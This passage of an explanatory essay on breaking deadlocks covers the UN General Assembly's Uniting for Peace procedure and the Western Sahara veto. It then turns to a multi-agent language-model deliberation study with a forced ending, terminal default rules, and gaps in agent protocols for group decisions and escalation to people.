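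The fourth step is much weaker because the Assembly's recommendations don't bind anyone. The resolution gave the Assembly no powers beyond those it already had under the UN Charter.

United Nations University counts 12 uses of the procedure, eight at the Council's request and four at the Assembly's. Some had practical effects. During the Suez Crisis in 1956, the Assembly authorised the first UN peacekeeping force. In 1960, when the Council was divided over its operation in the Congo, the Assembly reaffirmed the operation's mandate and called for more vigorous action.

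Recent results are more modest. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Council referred a deadlock to the Assembly for the first time in 40 years. The Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, but Russia didn't. In November 2022, the Assembly also recommended a register of war damage, and the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, created one six months later. On Gaza, the Assembly demanded a ceasefire and called for a conference on a two-state solution. The conference took place in July 2025, and 142 states endorsed its final declaration that September. The wider body could therefore express broad support and start new projects, but it couldn't compel the warring states.

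The procedure also doesn't start automatically. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, yet neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly has used Uniting for Peace for that war, although the Assembly has acted on it in other ways. Since 2022, a separate rule has required the Assembly to meet after every veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Anews' *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure after China, Russia veto* (2026) describes one such meeting, where members disagreed about whether the vetoed text would have eased or worsened the crisis. The Assembly met again on 1 October 2026 after China and Russia vetoed a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

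A case from later that month shows the limits of a compulsory debate. The mandate of the UN mission monitoring a ceasefire in Western Sahara was due to expire on 31 October. The United States proposed renewing it for a year under a new name, with Morocco's autonomy plan as the only basis for peace talks. Russia proposed renewing it for a year unchanged. The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* reports that the American draft won 11 of 15 votes but Russia vetoed it, and that the Russian draft won only three. Although both sides had proposed another year, the mission ended by default after 35 years.

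The Assembly debated the veto on 10 and 11 November but had no power to overturn it. Gaston argues in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly should go further and use its own authority to preserve the mission's most important functions. The Congo operation is a precedent for the Assembly keeping a mission going when the Council is divided. The lesson for the server company is to let the wider group decide, because if the core ties and the ten agents may only discuss the update, the servers will stay as they are.

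### A procedure that always closes

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, built a forced ending into a discussion among four language-model agents. One agent defines the problem, one looks for new options, one challenges the others' reasoning, and one, called the Integrator, combines their ideas. They propose options separately, criticise and revise them, and then score the finalists. The discussion can end if any of these conditions holds:

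- The leading option's score is ahead of the second by a set margin.
- Enough agents support the leading option.
- None of the remaining objections is serious enough to block it.

Otherwise, the agents go through another round. If they run out of rounds (the default limit is two), the system tries four methods in order until one of them produces a single winner:

1. It looks for the option that wins the most one-to-one comparisons. This can fail if three options form a cycle.
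2. It applies minimax regret, which selects the option whose worst shortfall, compared with the best choice in hindsight, is smallest.
3. It applies robust satisficing, which looks for an option that is good enough across a wide range of circumstances.
4. The Integrator picks one of the top two options.

A small example with invented costs shows how the second and third methods work:

| Option | Cost if the update is sound | Cost if it is faulty | Largest regret |
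|---|---|---|---|
| Install now | £0 | £40,000 | £35,000 |
| Leave the servers alone | £30,000 | £5,000 | £30,000 |
| Test on a spare machine first | £8,000 | £10,000 | £8,000 |

If the update is faulty, the best choice costs £5,000, so installing now costs £35,000 more than necessary. Testing first wins because it has the smallest worst-case regret. It would also win under robust satisficing if the company could accept any cost up to £12,000, since no other option stays below that limit in both cases.

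Prakash proves that every session ends after a limited number of rounds, but not that the resulting decision is good. The guarantee of a single winner depends on the fourth method, because the other three can all end in ties. The procedure's last resort is therefore a trusted core of one member, which also shapes the discussion beforehand.

In a test on 45 tasks, all sessions ended with a decision, but 51% needed the forced ending. A stronger language model scored the results from 1 to 10:

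| Method | All 45 tasks | Five tasks with scattered information | Five tasks with strong disagreement | Five routine tasks | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash's procedure | 8.24 | 9.56 | 8.15 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| One agent | 8.84 | 9.25 | 8.87 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Four separate answers, with a judge picking the best | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.68 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| Free debate among four agents | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.24 | 8.58 | 9,458 |

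The procedure used about 62 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) as a single agent, and scored lower overall. It had a clear advantage only when each viewpoint held part of the information needed for the answer. On the tasks with strong disagreement, which are the most likely to cause a deadlock, it did no better than free debate, though five tasks are too few to detect a small difference.

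The experiment also didn't show that the closing procedure improves decisions. When Prakash removed it and had a model summarise the discussion instead, the average score on 25 tasks was 8.33, which was not statistically significantly different from the full version's score. All four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, with reasoning switched off, so newer models might give different results. A language model did the scoring, but judges from two other companies also rated the procedure above free debate on a sample of the answers.

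The procedure's most useful feature for the server company may be the record it leaves. Every decision included a list of conditions for reopening the question, and 98% included a report of the minority's views. If six agents install an update over four objections, engineers can use the record of those objections to decide what to check first when something breaks.

### Why every sequence needs a last rule

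Adding another decision-maker makes deadlocks rarer but doesn't eliminate them. With 50 votes a week, or 2,600 a year, the first core leaves about 117 cases a year undecided. A second independent core of the same quality would leave about 11, and a third about one. If the core sends its ties back to the group and the group sends its ties to the core, a case could go back and forth forever.

Only a terminal rule can resolve every deadlock, and it must work even if no agent or person responds. "An engineer decides" doesn't qualify because the engineer may be on holiday, but adding "if the engineer hasn't decided by noon, the servers stay as they are" would make it terminal. Prakash's procedure would need a similar addition in case the Integrator crashed before choosing.

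The default outcome takes effect whether or not anyone has planned for it, as it did in Western Sahara. A good terminal rule makes the default deliberate, and the company can choose a different one for each kind of decision:

- A disconnected server stays offline until a fixed time, then comes back unless a new alarm has sounded.
- The company keeps the customer records.
- The outage report lists the cause as unknown, and engineers continue to look for it.
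- The two owners divide server time by a formula they accepted in advance.

A coin toss can also serve as the final rule for breaking a deadlock, but it suits only decisions where both options are acceptable. It should not decide whether to delete customer records, for example.

### What agent protocols leave out

Agents from different developers communicate through protocols, which are shared technical standards for messages. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked whether five protocols have rules for the steps of a group decision: membership, structured discussion, voting, recording dissent, escalation to people, and keeping a record that nobody can secretly alter.

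| Protocol | Main purpose | Steps it partly supports |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting agents to tools and data | Records |
| A2A | Finding other agents and giving them tasks | Membership |
| ACP | Exchanging structured messages | Membership and discussion |
| ANP | Routing messages between agents | None |
| ERC-8004 | Registering agents' identity and reputation on a blockchain | Membership and records |

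None of the five fully supports any of the six steps, and none even partly supports voting, recorded dissent or escalation to people. MCP lets a running tool ask a person for information, but has no rule for when a group's decision must go to a person.

An agent can still send the message "I vote to install the update" through A2A, but the protocol doesn't check whether the sender belongs to the group, whether it has already voted or whether seven votes are enough. Each company must write its own software for these checks. This is a small problem for a company that runs all ten agents and can operate its own vote counter, but a larger one when the agents have different owners, who would have to agree on the software and on who runs it.

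Developers could add the missing steps to A2A, which allows extensions with new data types and procedures. Kang and Diponegoro found no extensions for group decisions when they examined the protocols in June 2026, but they expected the gap to narrow within 6 to 12 months. Their ratings involve some judgement, and Kang works for a cloud services company, which may have a commercial interest in the subject.

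Their own example of the missing messages also lacks a terminal rule. One message passes a decision to a vice-president if the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6, but no message sets a deadline for the reply or an outcome if none arrives. The server company would have to add that rule itself, even with a protocol that could carry all these messages.
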